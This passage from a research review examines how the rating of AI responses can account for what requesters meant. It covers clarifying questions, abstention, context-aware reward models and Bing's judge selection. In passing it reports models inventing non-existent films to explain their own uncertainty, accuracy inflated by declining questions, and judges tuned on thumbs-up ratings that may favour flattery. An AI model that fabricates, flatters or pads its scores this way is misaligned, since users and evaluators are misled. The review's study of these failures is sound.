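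The shop was also easy to simulate because a table listed every product's true features. No such table exists for the effects of a cover letter or a treatment plan, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. In the test with people, those who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so they would not have known to mark down a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable.

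### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants often answer without asking because raters judge a clarifying question before anyone has replied to it. Their method continues the conversation for another turn before anyone rates the first response, and repeats this for several requesters who typed the same words but meant different things.

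In the second section's coffee example, 60 percent of requesters had normal blood pressure, and for them the warm response was worth 6 and the warning 5. For the rest, the warm response was worth 0 and the warning 8. The assistant could begin in four ways.

| First response | What people with normal blood pressure end up with | What people with high blood pressure end up with | Share who get the response that suits them best | Mean value |
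|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warm response | Warm response | Warm response | 60% | 3.6 |
| The warning | Warning | Warning | 40% | 6.2 |
| "Do you have high blood pressure?" | Warm response | Warning | 100% | 6.8 |
| "Do you take milk?" | Warm response | Warm response | 60% | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues rank initial responses by the share of requesters who end up with the right answer, so the question about blood pressure ranks highest. The question about milk doesn't change that share, so it ties with the warm response. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages pointless questions.

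Like a majority vote, the rule ranks the warm response above the warning, even though the warm response has a lower mean value. The burden of answering a question also affects the ranking only when there is a tie. If that burden takes 1 point off the value for each requester, asking is worth 5.8 on average, and the assistant should give the warning instead. A single answer that covered both groups might do better still, but Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work.

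Their experiment used short factual questions whose possible answers had already been collected. The researchers simulated one user for each known answer. The assistant wrote six clarifying questions for each original question, and a second model, which was told what each user was looking for, replied to them. The assistant then gave each user a final answer. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they expected, and trained the assistant on these rankings with DPO, the method described in the previous section.

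For comparison, they trained the same assistants on scores from an existing reward model, which rated each clarifying question without access to what followed. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how well the final answers matched the ones the users expected.

| Base model | Trained on scores for the question alone | Trained on the answers it led to | Gain on ambiguous questions | Gain on unambiguous questions |
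|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 32.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Looking ahead improved all three models by 4 to 6 points. But every model gained more on questions with one correct answer, where there was no intent to clarify. The simulated user knew the answer, and its replies may have worked as hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer. People may also have missed ambiguity in some of these questions. Either way, only part of the gain comes from learning what the user meant.

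The comparison also favours the new method because its rankings came from known correct answers to this kind of question, while the existing reward model was trained on general preferences. A fairer test would use the same source of judgment for both methods and vary only whether it has access to the next turn.

All these scores come from assistants that asked a question every time. When Zhang and colleagues let the assistants choose between asking and answering, F1 fell to between 24 and 29. The Llama 2 version had learned what to ask much better than when to ask. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, while random choices that asked equally often would match 52.1 percent of the time.

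### Deciding whether to ask, answer or decline

In Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, a model examines its own uncertainty by writing ten answers to a question and reading them all before it replies. If they agree, it answers. If they reflect different readings of the question, it replies with a question about which one the user meant. If they contradict one another on the facts, it replies that it doesn't know.

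Without this step, the six models in the study asked for clarification or declined on only about 3 percent of the questions. With it, and with a second round after any clarification, the best of three prompts for each model raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points. But the score leaves out questions that a model declines. Suppose a model would answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, and it declines 40 questions, including 5 that it would have got right. Its accuracy rises from 40 to 58 percent (35 out of 60) without any new correct answers. Declining may be the right decision, but it doesn't help the model work out what the user meant. For the two Qwen models, declining accounted for most of the improvement.

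The models had trouble distinguishing an unclear question from a gap in their own knowledge. Depending on the model, 55 to 64 percent of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 58.5 percent of all the questions. Sometimes they made up an ambiguity. When the ten answers named different actors for the same film role, a model might invent several versions of the film to explain the disagreement, then ask the user which one they meant.

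### Having a model supply the context

If nobody can reach the requester, a model can make up plausible context for them, as in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues. A profile based on the person's past behaviour, like the summaries of past ratings that Wang and colleagues gave their judge, is more accurate than invented context.

Developers can also have a model play the requester. Li and colleagues did this by giving GPT-4 short biographies of imaginary people. GPT-4 was a fairly good substitute for real participants on tasks involving articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions, so simulated users may be least reliable where people's values differ most.

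A reward model can take context as an extra input. It learns a score r(x, c, y) for response y to request x in context c, instead of r(x, y), so it can reverse its ranking of the two coffee responses for someone with high blood pressure. Pitis and colleagues built training data in which the better response changes with the context. They found that existing preference models benefited from added context but didn't make full use of it. A reward model they trained on this data outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on their tests.

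Someone still has to supply the context c. If it is uncertain, the developer can take a weighted average over the possible contexts, as the ideal rater in the second section does. But scores learned from votes may not reflect how much is at stake in each context.

### Choosing a judge that agrees with real searchers

Developers can collect requesters' intent carefully for a sample of ratings, instead of for every one, and use that sample to choose a judge. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this for its search engine, Bing.

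Microsoft had employees, contractors and members of the public rate results for their own searches, usually at or near the time they searched. It recorded the query, a description of what the person needed, details such as location and date, and at least two results that the person had marked good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. The researchers looked for the model and prompt that agreed best with the searchers, then used that combination to rate results for other searches. Trained people check a sample of its ratings every week.

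The chosen judge, based on GPT-4, predicted the searchers' own preferences 28 percent more accurately than ordinary crowdworkers did. Microsoft's employees were 24 percent more accurate than ordinary crowdworkers, and its best-trained crowdworkers were 19 percent more accurate. Compared with ordinary crowdworkers, the judge cost a twentieth as much and employees cost eight times as much. These figures depend on Microsoft's own contracts and training, but they show that an automated judge can match requesters' preferences better than people who didn't make the request.

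A second experiment shows why the sample of real preferences is necessary. Thomas and colleagues tested 32 prompts on a public collection of search topics, where the people who wrote the topics had also judged the documents. The prompts' agreement with those people ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Rewording one of the best prompts in 42 ways, without changing its meaning, gave values from 0.50 to 0.72. Nobody could have picked the best prompt just by reading them. But in 1,000 random splits of the documents, the prompt that did best on the first half always beat the simplest prompt on the second half.

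The same experiment measured how much it helped to tell the judge what the searcher wanted. Adding a short description of the need raised kappa by 0.01 on average, and adding a longer account of which documents would count raised it by 0.06. Having the judge score topic and trustworthiness before the overall rating helped much more, raising kappa by 0.21. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the model may already have known enough about these topics for the longer account to add little. The result might be quite different for a personal request, where the missing facts aren't public.

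Selecting a judge in this way can correct a shared bias. If a judge rewards polish more than searchers do, it will agree with them less often, and the developer will choose another. But selection can't supply missing facts about the requester. A judge that sees only the coffee question has no information about whether the requester has high blood pressure, however it was selected, so at best its ratings will match those of the typical requester.

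The method also depends on requesters who rate well. A judge chosen for its agreement with ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings, for example, might have favoured flattery. And agreement with requesters may be harder to achieve outside web search, since the judges tested on MyScholarQA could not predict which outputs would satisfy researchers.

### Cost, privacy and people who don't know yet

Most of the burden falls on requesters when they have to answer questions, and on developers when a model simulates the requesters. Writing ten answers before each reply multiplies the computing needed, though a developer could do this only for requests where a mistake would be serious. Microsoft's approach spreads the effort best, because a searcher's careful rating helps to choose a judge that then rates many other searches.

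Privacy is a stronger objection to methods that pass on context for each request. A requester may be willing to tell an assistant about their blood pressure but not want a contractor to read about it. Li and colleagues warn that even a small amount of information can let a model predict other personal characteristics. Giving raters the requirement without the reason, such as "no gluten" instead of a diagnosis, can reduce the risk. So can letting requesters see and correct what a system has inferred about them, which is possible with the plain-language descriptions that Gao and colleagues use.

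Invented context may be worse than none, because it can lead a rater to confidently apply the wrong standard. The false goals in the planning puzzles and the non-existent films are examples. Developers could reduce this risk by recording which parts of the context came from the requester and which a model guessed, and by checking whether changing the guessed parts changes the rating.

Intent is hardest to bring into the rating when the requester hasn't yet decided what they want. Someone planning a first trip to Switzerland may not know whether they care more about museums or mountains until they see two itineraries. Rating the itineraries against a statement written in advance would apply a standard the traveller is about to abandon, while a rating the traveller gives afterwards may reflect whichever itinerary was more persuasive. Collecting both, and asking again after the trip, would help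 to distinguish persuasion from a real discovery about what they want. If the traveller still wants what they first wrote down but regrets their choice, the itinerary probably misled them. If they are happy with the trip but would now write a different statement, the itinerary may have helped them find out what they wanted.
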